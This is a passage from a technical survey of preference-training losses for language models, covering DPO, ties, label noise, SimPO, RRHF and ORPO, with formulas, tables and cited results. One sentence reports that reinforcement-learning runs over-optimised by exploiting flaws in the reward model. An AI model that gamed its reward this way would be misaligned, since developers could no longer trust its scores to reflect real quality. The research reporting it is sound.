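Zhang and Ranganath instead conclude from the mismatch between loss and behaviour that, if win rate is the only kind of score the data support, developers should train for it as directly as possible. RLHF does so under the Bradley-Terry model, with log-odds as the curve. DPO shares RLHF's optimum but doesn't train for win rate directly, because before the model reaches that optimum, a lower DPO loss can go with a lower win rate. One reason is that DPO trains on a fixed set of answers. A change that ranks those answers better can also shift probability to bad answers outside the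 dataset, as in likelihood displacement. Training on fresh samples from the model wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the loss would still reward predicting people's choices accurately rather than producing answers they like. Zhang and Ranganath therefore advise developers to choose among saved versions of a DPO model by win rate instead of loss.

To test whether the curve matters in practice, they also trained Pythia-2.8b, a small language model, on two datasets with each of the three curves from the first table. For each dataset, they compared the curves in 12 settings, combining four values of $\beta$ with three ways of estimating preferences. A separate model supplied the preference labels and judged the results. On Anthropic's dataset, the identity had the highest win rate in 8 of the 12 settings. On the OpenAssistant dataset, it led in only 2, while the logarithm and the log-odds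 led in 5 each. Many of the differences were within the margin of error.

How well a model was optimised predicted its win rate much better than the choice of curve did. Methods that train directly for win rate have the best theoretical properties but are also the hardest to optimise, and RLHF fell well short of its theoretical optimum. At this scale, noise from training seems to have swamped any effect of the curve. The test also favoured the identity curve, because it scored every model by its ordinary win rate, which that curve maximises. Training on log-odds could have worked exactly as intended, by raising win probabilities from 98% to 99%, and barely improved that score.

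## Ties, indifference and mislabelled comparisons

The losses described so far need a winner in every record. But sometimes the answers are equally good, or the labeller can't tell which is better. If labellers have to choose anyway, their votes tend towards an even split.

### Three ways to reach an even split

If a hundred labellers compare two answers about painkillers and fifty pick each, at least three quite different things could have happened:

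- Everyone is indifferent. One answer says "400 mg" and the other "400 milligrams", and the labellers click on either.
- The labellers are divided. One answer is brief and the other thorough. Half of the labellers strongly want brevity, and the other half strongly want detail.
- The labellers are guessing. The answers disagree about whether a drug is safe with alcohol. Everyone wants the correct answer, but nobody knows which one it is.

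In all three populations, each response is marked as preferred in half of the records. The slope of the average Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the reward gap $\Delta$ is therefore $\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12$. This is zero only at $\Delta = 0$, so the model that minimises the loss keeps the reference model's odds between the two responses.

That is harmless for the spelling of "milligrams", where training can give up either version for something more useful. It is a poor outcome for the divided labellers, because a model that picks a length at random, or always picks the same one, disappoints about half of its users. A model that asks, or takes a hint from the user's wording, could satisfy nearly everyone. For the labellers who guessed, a gap of zero misrepresents what they want, since they would all prefer the correct answer, probably strongly. The model should check the claim or admit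 doubt, and the developer should send the pair to a pharmacist.

### Two models of ties

An obvious remedy is to let labellers declare a tie. Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties decades ago, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) incorporates two of these extensions into DPO.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed one in 1967. They reasoned that some judges can't perceive small differences. A labeller perceives the reward gap plus some logistic noise, and names a winner only if the result is larger than a threshold $\alpha$:

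$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\Delta-\alpha), \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-\Delta-\alpha)$$

The remaining probability goes to a tie. The extra parameter $\alpha$ is a just-noticeable difference, in the same units as the reward. At $\alpha = 0$ there are no ties and the model is Bradley-Terry. At $\alpha = \ln 3$, or about 1.10, equally good answers tie half the time.

Roger Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from Luce's choice axiom instead. The odds of A winning against B winning stay at $e^{\Delta}$, and the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

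$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+2\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+2\nu}$$

Here $\nu$ is a propensity to tie and involves no claim about perception. For two equally good answers, it is the odds of a tie against a win for either side, so $\nu = 1$ again means that they tie half the time.

With a tie button, the indifferent labellers would mostly declare ties and the divided ones would declare none, so their records would differ. But the fitted gap would still be zero for both groups. Both models use one tie parameter for all prompts, so they can't represent a high tie rate on one pair and a low rate on another when both gaps are zero. A developer would have to look at the tie counts directly to tell the two groups apart.

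### Forcing ties and throwing them away

Most preference datasets contain no ties, either because labellers had to choose or because the developer removed the close cases. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) work out the effect of forced choice. They assume that people follow the Rao-Kupper model, which allows ties, and flip a coin when they would rather declare one. When responses A and B are compared, A's recorded share of wins is then its probability of winning plus half the probability of a tie, and a Bradley-Terry fit underestimates the reward gap between them.

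The next table shows the gaps that a Bradley-Terry fit would reach with unlimited labels for every pair, if equally good answers tie half the time:

| True gap | Rao-Kupper, ties forced | Rao-Kupper, ties discarded | Davidson, ties forced | Davidson, ties discarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.47 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 2.80 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.51 | 5.05 | 2 | 4 |

If people follow Davidson's model, neither forcing a choice nor discarding ties does any harm. Forcing halves every gap, which a developer can undo by halving $\beta$, and discarding changes nothing. If people have a perceptual threshold, both practices change how much a gap on one prompt counts relative to a gap on another. A gap of 4 should count for four gaps of 1, but it counts for 4.6 of them after forcing and 3.4 after discarding. So whether it is safe to drop ties depends on why people tie, and a developer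 can't tell that from the remaining records.

When each pair has only one label, discarding a tie deletes the pair. Chen and colleagues note that this is common. Meta's Llama 3 team discarded pairs of similar responses before running DPO, and the developers of Qwen2, a family of Chinese models, trained on only the highest- and lowest-scoring of several sampled responses. The HelpSteer2-Preference filter mentioned earlier also removed pairs on which labellers were evenly divided.

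A model trained without ties can assign very different rewards to equally good outputs. Chen and colleagues trained a translation model with DPO on clear preferences only, then measured its reward gaps on new pairs of equally good translations. The gaps averaged 0.7, but their standard deviation was 13.2, and a gap of 13 implies near-certainty that one translation is preferred. When they added ties to the training data and used the Rao-Kupper loss, the standard deviation fell to 1.3.

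They also suspect that telling people to always pick a winner has made their judgments fit the Bradley-Terry model better than they otherwise would. If so, a good fit is partly due to the labelling form.

### Training with ties

To build a dataset with ties, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, they took the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt, according to an earlier DPO model. They then compared training on clear pairs alone with three ways of adding the ties. The table gives the best result for each method, with the smallest KL divergence at which the method reached it in brackets. (It leaves out one DPO run that scored 67.7 by producing translations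 about three times too long.)

| Training | Chinese-English translation, BLEURT | Summaries, win rate against human-written ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.6 (0) | 37.5% (0) |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29) | 71.5% (57) |
| DPO, ties recorded as wins | 66.6 (18) | 69.5% (71) |
| Rao-Kupper loss, with ties | 67.1 (12) | 68.0% (12) |
| Davidson loss, with ties | 67.1 (13) | 71.5% (54) |

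Modelling the ties didn't raise the best score, but in translation it achieved the same score with less than half the departure from the reference model. The summarization results are less clear, because each win rate comes from 256 summaries and has a standard error of about 3 points. The clearest difference was at a fixed $\beta$ of 0.3, where DPO with ties recorded as wins reached 58.6%, against 68.0% for the Rao-Kupper loss and 68.8% for the Davidson loss. Swapping the winner and loser in every tied pair raised DPO's win rate to 60.9%, which suggests those labels carried little information.

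No one declared any of these ties, and a small gap between scores doesn't establish that people are indifferent. Liu and colleagues have the same problem. As evidence that ties are common, they cite pairs in Anthropic's dialogue data to which ten reward models gave an average gap near zero. One pair answers a question about the themes of *Oliver Twist*. The first answer lists several, including the temptations of London, and the second rambles about homelessness. The average gap is 0.0, but a student could easily care which answer they got.

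They also had two language models mark the ties in that dataset of over 160,000 pairs. Llama3-70b marked 847 and Qwen2-72b marked 3,553, about four times as many, so the number of "equally good" pairs depended heavily on which model did the marking. In their experiments, a loss that allows for ties beat DPO more often as the share of tied pairs in training grew. Their separate correction for datasets without ties raised a small model's accuracy from 53% to 60%. However, the algorithm as printed seems to shrink the learned gaps further instead of restoring them, so it is unclear why the correction helped.

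More recent work uses ties to remove preferences that developers consider mistaken. Labellers often favour long or flattering answers, and more data of the same kind doesn't correct this. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore take a preferred answer, change only a feature of this sort, and add the two versions to ordinary DPO training with a coin flip deciding the winner. If $m$ is the model's reward gap between the versions, the average slope of the loss in $m$ is

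$$\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$$

The pull towards zero is strong when the model has a firm preference and disappears when it has none. Under some simplifying assumptions, the ties with the largest gaps are the most useful on average. In tests that included large language models, selected ties reduced reliance on the unwanted features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

Choosing the winner at random is deliberate here, and it requires someone to make a deliberate value judgment that length is irrelevant to quality. If users do want shorter answers, choosing at random between a short version and a long one trains the model to ignore that preference.

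### When some labels are wrong

*ROPO* (2024) reports that studies have found noise in 20% to 40% of preference labels. But it counts both incorrect labels and ambiguous preferences as noise, and the two need different treatment. The InstructGPT labellers' 73% agreement, for instance, could come from labellers who share a standard and make errors 16% of the time, or from labellers who make no errors but have different preferences.

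Suppose a developer believes that each label has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being backwards. A common response is label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, adapted to DPO in 2023. It treats each record as a weighted mixture of the recorded preference and its reverse:

$$\ell = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The slope with respect to the gap is $\sigma(\Delta) - (1-\varepsilon)$. It is zero when

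$$\Delta = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With a flip rate of 10%, the loss is lowest when the reward gap is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Even if every labeller picks the safe dose over the dangerous one, a gap above 2.2 raises the loss, and training pushes it back down. The assumed flip rate therefore also limits how strong any preference can become. In DPO the gap is $\beta$ times the change in log-odds, so the odds can rise by at most a factor of 9 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 3.5 billion when $\beta$ is 0.1.

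Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that smoothing doesn't undo the effect of wrong labels. Their alternative subtracts the reversed record instead of adding it:

$$\ell = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To see why this works, let $L$ be the ordinary loss on the correct label and $L'$ the ordinary loss on the reversed one. A recorded label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reversed with probability $\varepsilon$. When we average the new loss over both cases, the $L'$ terms cancel and the coefficient of $L$ is $\big((1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\big)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which equals 1. The noisy data therefore give the same loss on average as clean data would.

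Smoothing and robust DPO use the same number to move the gap in opposite directions. These are the gaps that minimise each loss at a flip rate of 10%:

| Recorded share for A | Ordinary log loss | Smoothing | Robust DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.47 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | No limit |
| 100% | No limit | 2.20 | No limit |

In the 90% row, robust DPO treats all ten dissenting votes as errors, so it takes the result as unanimous and lets the gap grow without limit. That is right if the dissenters misclicked, but if they meant their votes, the loss disregards a real minority preference. Smoothing makes the opposite mistake when labels are clean, because it builds in some doubt even where nobody dissented.

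Under ordinary DPO, a comparison's weight in the gradient shrinks towards zero as the model favours the recorded preference more strongly. Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO adds a constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to this weight, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. The constant is 0.125 at a flip rate of 10% and 2 at 40%. The weight therefore never falls below that constant, however strongly the model already favours the recorded preference.

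Chowdhury and colleagues begin with a third option, which includes the flips in the predicted probability and minimises $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon\sigma(-\Delta)]$. This loss is minimised by the same gaps as robust DPO, but it largely ignores records whose labels the model considers very unlikely. At a gap of −5, the pull is 0.05, compared with 0.99 for ordinary DPO. A lone expert whose label conflicts with a confident prediction would therefore have almost no influence.

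In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and reversed 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO matched ordinary DPO on clean labels, with an average reward of 0.99. On the noisy labels, ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and smoothing reached 0.83. Smoothing did help with a separate reward model, raising the result from 0.78 to 0.87, but the robust loss raised it to 0.94. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, robust DPO improved Llama-2-7b's win rate over the starting model by 51%, ordinary DPO by 46% and smoothing by 39%.

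The film-review test favours the robust loss, because the researchers had removed close pairs and then added exactly the kind of error that the loss corrects. According to their theory, the robust loss needs about 1.6 times as much data at a 10% flip rate, and 25 times as much at 40%, to reach the same guarantee as with no flipped labels.

Real errors are unlikely to be this uniform. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) distinguishes random flips from uncertain judgments that depend on the reward gap. The sigmoid already describes the second kind, so a developer who adds a flip rate to it also assumes random flips that are as common on obvious comparisons as on close ones. *RE-PO* objects to treating all labels as equally reliable, and lists varying expertise and inconsistent instructions among the causes of noise. A developer who uses a single flip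 rate assumes that a pharmacist's vote on a drug interaction is no more reliable than anyone else's.

### Telling the cases apart

Bare votes don't show whether an even split reflects indifference, uncertainty or disagreement. Even so, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* suggests that its model's distribution over ratings can help distinguish these cases, with a wide distribution indicating uncertainty and several peaks indicating disagreement among annotators. The method's basic loss also gives no credit when two answers receive the same rating, so for an evenly split pair it is lowest when, for example, the model always rates one answer 5 and rates the other 1 half the time and 9 the other half. Those two peaks would suggest disagreement even if every labeller was indifferent.

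Telling the cases apart takes different data. There is also a fourth case to consider, in which each labeller is torn. A labeller might see that one answer is more accurate and the other kinder, and have no way of weighing accuracy against kindness. Philosophers call such options incomparable. Three follow-up tests would, in principle, separate all four:

| Test | Indifferent | Divided | Guessing | Torn |
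| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the same labeller again | Choices vary | Choices repeat | Choices vary | Choices vary |
| Allow time to look things up | Choices still vary | Choices repeat | Most pick the correct answer | Choices still vary |
| Improve A slightly | A wins | Still near even | A wins | Still near even |

The last test works because a small improvement breaks a true tie but doesn't settle a conflict between accuracy and kindness. The improvement must be noticeable but small compared with the differences in accuracy and kindness. The tests can also fail if labellers remember their earlier choices, or if torn labellers look divided because they have a habit such as always picking the kinder answer.

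Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, propose asking directly. Labellers can say that A is better, that B is better, that they are indifferent, or that the two are incomparable. Each option has a separate reward for each objective. With two objectives and gaps $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, each label's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score:

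| Label | Score |
| --- | --- |
| A is better | $(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$ |
| B is better | $-(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$ |
| Indifferent | $a$ |
| Incomparable | $b + \gamma\,\lvert\delta_1-\delta_2\rvert/\sqrt2$ |

The parameters $a$ and $b$ are the general tendencies to answer "indifferent" and "incomparable", and $\gamma$ is sensitivity to conflict between the objectives. With $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, if the answers are equal on both objectives, the model predicts "indifferent" 48% of the time and "incomparable" 17%. If A leads by 2 on accuracy and trails by 2 on kindness, it predicts "indifferent" 13% of the time and "incomparable" 78%. Forced choice would produce an even split in both cases. With only one objective and no "incomparable" label, the model reduces to Davidson's.

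The extra label removes some of the convenience that made the log loss attractive. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases has a log loss that is convex in the gaps. "Incomparable" should be the most likely label when A is far ahead on accuracy and far behind on kindness, or the reverse. Halfway between those extremes the answers are equal, and "indifferent" should be most likely. The loss on an "incomparable" record therefore has a hump in the middle, and training can get stuck on one side of it.

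Even with unlimited labels, a developer can recover only part of what people want. If the comparisons are sufficiently varied, the developer can always recover the total reward across objectives. With two objectives, the developer can also recover the separate rewards, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards fit the labels equally well. To separate real conflict from a general habit of answering "incomparable", the data must also include pairs that differ in the same way but by different amounts. These results assume that the model is correct and that the developer knows the number of objectives. Drago and colleagues illustrate them only in a simple grid world.

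Abstention is something a labeller does, not an attitude to the answers. People skip a comparison because they are torn, don't know, find the text offensive or want to finish early. Drago and colleagues say that developers usually discard such samples, though Zhou and colleagues' axioms allow for abstention. Discarding them is safe only if the people who skip would have voted like those who don't. If 60 of 100 labellers mildly favour A, 40 strongly favour B, and 30 of the mild ones skip the question, B wins 40 to 30. That is the wrong result if the developer wants to count every labeller's preference equally, but it may be right by accident if the developer cares about strength of feeling. To find out whether the recorded winner is right, the developer would need to keep the skipped comparisons, ask people why they skipped, and persuade a random sample of them to choose.

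## Averaging over tokens, and odds ratios against probability ratios

Losses such as DPO score a response by its probability under the language model, which depends heavily on length. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and each extra token multiplies that product by a number below one. Suppose every token has probability 0.5 in a 20-token answer and 0.6 in a 200-token answer. The log-probability is −13.9 for the short answer and −102.2 for the long one, even though each token in the long answer is more probable.

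Researchers who test language models on multiple-choice questions have the same problem. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains that picking the option with the highest log-probability often means picking the shortest one. It lists three remedies. Testers can divide by the number of tokens, or by the number of bytes, which doesn't depend on how the software splits text into tokens. They can also subtract the log-probability that the model gives to the same option without the question. DPO's reference model works a little like this last remedy, because it supplies a baseline for the same text. Several other preference losses divide by the number of tokens. Writing $|y|$ for that number, they replace the probability of a response with its length-averaged probability:

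$$\bar p(y) = \pi_\theta(y)^{1/|y|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it is 0.5 for the short answer above and 0.6 for the long one.

### RRHF and SimPO

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, were among the first to use this average in a preference loss. They collect several responses to each prompt, from any mixture of models and people, and rank them. For each pair, the loss is

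$$\max\big(0,\ \log\bar p(y_l) - \log\bar p(y_w)\big)$$

They then add a fine-tuning loss on the top-ranked response. The ranking part is a hinge loss with its corner at zero, so it is zero for any pair already in the right order. They left out a margin because results were good without one and tuning it took time. They don't justify averaging over tokens where they define the score. As printed, the fine-tuning part sums over tokens while the ranking part averages over them, so length counts only in the fine-tuning part.

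RRHF was attractive because it was simple. It needs one or two models in memory during training, compared with four for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. In a small human evaluation against PPO, it won 27 comparisons, tied 48 and lost 25.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, put the average inside the logistic loss and dropped the reference model:

$$\ell_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\bar p(y_w) - \log\bar p(y_l)\big] - \gamma\Big)$$

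Here $\gamma$ is a fixed margin, and $\beta$ only scales the gap, since there is no reference model to stay close to. Meng and colleagues give two reasons for averaging. Without a reference model, training on summed log-probabilities has to inflate the probability of long sequences whenever the chosen response is longer, which can make the output degenerate. They also want the training score to match the quantity that guides generation. They found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the lower length-averaged probability in almost half of the pairs that DPO's own score ranked correctly.

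The second reason applies only to some ways of generating responses. Beam search and some other search procedures rank candidate responses by average log-probability. But a chatbot that samples one token at a time produces each response according to its total probability, without using the average. Meng and colleagues call the match approximate.

SimPO had no derivation comparable to DPO's until Çağatan and Akgün (2025) supplied one in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, the average of $-\log\pi(y)$ over the model's own answers, which rewards varied output. If $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus, the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$. The same steps as in DPO then give a loss on $\alpha\,[\log\pi(y_w) - \log\pi(y_l)]$, with no reference model. These are log-probabilities of whole responses.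 Çağatan and Akgün state that SimPO's division by length and its margin are practical fixes that do not follow from the derivation.

A different bonus nearly produces the division. Suppose that the developer rewards unpredictability per token, which is the average of $-\log\pi(y)/|y|$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) = \frac{\alpha}{|y|}\big(\log\pi(y) + 1\big) + c$$

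where $c$ is the same for every answer to the prompt. The reward gap is then SimPO's gap without the margin, plus $\alpha(1/|y_w| - 1/|y_l|)$. With $\alpha$ at 2 and lengths of 50 and 200 tokens, that extra term is only 0.03. So averaging does correspond closely to an objective, although it isn't obvious why anyone would want a model to be unpredictable per token.

Çağatan and Akgün tried this bonus in reinforcement learning, with models trained on their own fresh samples to summarise Reddit posts. At the learning rate that suited the KL penalty, every model soon over-optimised, exploiting flaws in the reward model. At a lower rate, the smallest model trained stably and improved, but it did about as well with the bonus set to zero. They suspect that SimPO works because a fixed dataset and the margin stand in for the missing reference model.

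### Quality as a rate per token

Averaging over tokens treats an answer's quality as a rate per token. Suppose a 40-token answer about two painkillers gives one caveat, a 120-token answer gives three, and the model gives every token the same probability. The two answers get the same score, so the extra caveats add nothing to the longer answer's score. If labellers prefer the longer answer, training can fit that preference only by making its tokens more predictable, on average, than those of the shorter one.

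Whether that is a fault depends on the task. *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (2024) writes the reward as length multiplied by a reward per token, and trains only for the reward per token. It suggests length is probably a spurious feature when the aim is to prevent harmful behaviour, but longer answers may contain more useful information when the aim is to help. Many preference datasets contain both kinds of prompt, and a developer who averages over tokens treats both the same way.

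Averaging still leaves the score dependent on length, because it rewards predictable padding. If someone adds 50 tokens of boilerplate, each with probability 0.9, to a 50-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5, the length-averaged probability rises from 0.5 to 0.67. With summed log-probabilities and no reference model, the same padding would lower the score, because every added token does.

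The division also changes which text training adjusts most. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) applies it to DPO by dividing each response's log-ratio to the reference model by the number of tokens in the response. The gradient for each response then carries a factor of $1/|y|$. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 50. Summing gives every token's log-probability equal weight, so the longer response gets four times the total weight. Averaging gives both responses the same total weight, so training pushes each rejected token's log-probability down four times as hard as it pushes each chosen token's up. The developer has to decide whether to give equal weight to tokens or to responses.

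Weighting every token in a response equally is also questionable. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues argue that losses such as DPO and SimPO don't fully reflect how much the first tokens of a response matter during generation. If an answer opens with "Yes" when it should open with "No", the rest may be wrong too, but an average over 100 tokens gives that word 1% of the weight.

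A less visible consequence concerns disagreement between labellers. Suppose that 75% of labellers prefer A to B, that both answers have the same length, and that $\beta$ is 2 with no margin. (Meng and colleagues recommend values between 2 and 2.5.) The average SimPO loss is lowest when $\bar p(A)$ is $\sqrt3$, or about 1.7, times $\bar p(B)$. That sounds moderate, but the odds between whole responses are this ratio raised to the power of the length:

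| Length of both answers | Odds of A against B under SimPO |
| --- | --- |
| 1 token | 1.7 |
| 10 tokens | 243 |
| 100 tokens | about $7 \times 10^{23}$ |

DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1 multiplies the reference model's odds by 59,000 at every length. Under SimPO, the same 25% minority has some influence on one-word answers and practically none on a paragraph. Real training stops well short of these optima, but dividing by length still pushes the model further toward the majority's preference on long answers than on short ones. None of the arguments for averaging justifies this difference.

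### How much averaging helps

Meng and colleagues tested the effect of the division by removing it. They trained two versions of Mistral-7B, one from a base model and one from a model that already followed instructions. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which an automatic judge compares each model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-controlled rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

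| Training | Base, length-controlled | Base, raw | Instruct, length-controlled | Instruct, raw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 26.8% | 24.9% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 34.8% |
| SimPO with sums | 11.9% | 13.2% | 19.1% | 19.7% |

Without the division, the model wrote long, repetitive text. For this model, the correlation between response length and average log-probability was 0.82, compared with 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean longer output, since DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

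So a loss without a reference model badly needs some correction for length. DPO needs it less, because its reference model already partly corrects for length. When Zhao and colleagues added averaging to DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers became about a tenth shorter on average. The length-controlled win rate rose from 41.9% to 44.3%, but the raw win rate barely changed, from 42.3% to 42.4%. Averaging helped the most of the six changes they tested one at a time, and removing it from their final method hurt performance more than removing either of the other two components tested.

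The length-controlled measure discounts length, so it partly builds in the assumption it is used to test. There is a good reason for the adjustment, since it makes the benchmark agree better with users' votes on Chatbot Arena. But a developer whose users want thorough answers would learn more from the raw rate, which shows that averaging kept quality steady with less text. That is a benefit, though a smaller one than the length-controlled figures suggest.

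Developers still use length normalisation. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of length-normalised losses that includes versions of DPO. One setting combines a logistic term on the gap between scores with a smaller term on the absolute scores. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores groups of answers, also divides by length.

### The odds ratio in ORPO

*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) used the same average a few months before SimPO, in a less familiar formula. Hong and colleagues wanted to combine preference training with supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate good responses. When they fine-tuned a small model on only the chosen responses from Anthropic's dataset in a pilot test, the rejected responses became more probable too, presumably because they resemble the chosen ones in subject and style. They therefore added a mild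 penalty for rejected responses to the fine-tuning loss, which removed the need for a reference model and a separate training stage.

The penalty uses odds. For a length-averaged probability $\bar p$, let

$$\text{odds}(y) = \frac{\bar p(y)}{1-\bar p(y)}$$

The loss for one record is then

$$\ell_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log\bar p(y_w) \;-\; \lambda\,\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)$$

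The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison.

Hong and colleagues say that odds of $k$ mean the model is $k$ times more likely to generate the response than not. That is true if the odds are computed from the probability of the whole response, but the formula uses a length-averaged probability, $\bar p$. For a response of more than one token, $1-\bar p$ isn't the probability of any event. A 100-token response with $\bar p = 0.8$ has odds of 4, yet the model would generate it about twice in ten billion attempts.

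To compare this with the probability ratio in SimPO and RRHF, write $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the two probabilities and separate the logarithms:

$$\log\frac{p_w/(1-p_w)}{p_l/(1-p_l)} = \log\frac{p_w}{p_l} + \log\frac{1-p_l}{1-p_w}$$

The second term on the right is the whole difference between the two measures, and it is significant only when at least one of the probabilities is fairly high:

| Chosen and rejected probabilities | Log probability ratio | Log odds ratio |
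| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 and 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| $0.9^{100}$ and $0.8^{100}$ | 11.78 | 11.78 |

The last row gives the probabilities of whole 100-token responses with the same per-token averages as the row above, 0.9 and 0.8. These probabilities are so small that both $1-p_w$ and $1-p_l$ are almost exactly 1, and the two measures differ by less than 0.00003. For nearly all practical purposes, then, ORPO's odds ratio differs from a probability ratio only because Hong and colleagues average over tokens before computing it.

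Its effect is to make the size of a gap depend on how predictable the text is. Suppose one response has a length-averaged probability 1.125 times that of the other. The log odds ratio is 0.81 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, but only 0.13 if they are 0.09 and 0.08. Zhao and colleagues express this as a bound. Near the point where the two responses are equally probable, ORPO's comparison term behaves like a length-averaged DPO loss without a reference model, in which the gap is multiplied by

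$$\frac{1}{1-p_l}$$

This factor is about 1 when the rejected response's length-averaged probability is low and 5 when that probability is 0.8. The model's confidence in the rejected wording therefore determines how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others. Formulaic text, such as a standard disclaimer, would tend to get a larger factor than unusual prose, regardless of what labellers care about.

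### Whether the odds ratio is milder

Hong and colleagues chose the odds ratio for stability. They argue that a probability ratio forces more extreme discrimination against rejected responses, which could damage a model that is still learning the domain through fine-tuning.

A good argument for using an odds ratio is that probabilities can't exceed 1. If the rejected response has a length-averaged probability of 0.8, the log probability ratio can never exceed 0.22, however probable the chosen response becomes. Training can increase the ratio further only by making the rejected response less probable. Suppose the chosen response has a length-averaged probability of 0.95 and the target log ratio is 1.10. The rejected response's probability then has to fall to 0.32 if the loss uses a probability ratio, but only to 0.86 if it uses an odds ratio.

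But a developer can get nearly the same result by multiplying the log probability ratio by a constant, as $\beta$ does in SimPO. With $\beta$ at 10, the rejected response only has to fall to 0.85. Meng and colleagues report that a $\beta$ of about 10 improved results for Llama-3-Instruct.

The same objection applies to the simulation that Hong and colleagues offer in support. They drew 50,000 pairs of probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, then plotted the log odds ratio and the log probability ratio, multiplying the latter by 0.2 or by 1. The odds ratio had a much wider spread, so the same pair of probabilities tends to produce a larger gap, and the loss needs less additional discrimination to reach a given level. The spreads can be worked out exactly:

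| Measure | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- |
| Log probability ratio, multiplied by 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Log probability ratio, multiplied by 1 | 1.41 |
| Log odds ratio | 2.57 |

Multiplying the log probability ratio by 1.8 would give it the same spread as the log odds ratio, so the comparison mostly reflects the choice of multiplier. DPO commonly uses multipliers of around 0.1 or 0.2, but it applies them to log-probabilities summed over the whole response. For a 100-token response, a multiplier of 0.2 on the sum equals a multiplier of 20 on the average.

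Uniform draws are also a poor model of language. They treat the two probabilities as independent, but two responses to the same prompt from the same model are often about equally predictable. And the probability of a whole response is almost never near the middle of the range.

Hong and colleagues also trained a model with each ratio on UltraFeedback, keeping the other settings the same. With the probability ratio, the average log-probability of rejected responses quickly fell below −4 (a length-averaged probability of about 0.02). With the odds ratio, it fell that far only after the model had overfitted. This supports the claim that the odds ratio discriminates more mildly, at the settings they tested. But they didn't tune the multiplier for each ratio, and in this test they measured log-probabilities, not the quality of the answers.

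### What the gradient does

The gradient shows how the odds ratio acts during training. The slope of $-\log\sigma(s)$ is $-\sigma(-s)$, and the log-odds rise by $1/(1-p)$ for each unit increase in $\log p$. The gradient of the comparison term, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is therefore

$$-\delta\left[\frac{\nabla\log p_w}{1-p_w} - \frac{\nabla\log p_l}{1-p_l}\right], \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{1+\text{odds}(y_w)/\text{odds}(y_l)}$$

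(Hong and colleagues omit the leading minus sign, because their derivation starts from $\log\sigma$ instead of $-\log\sigma$.)

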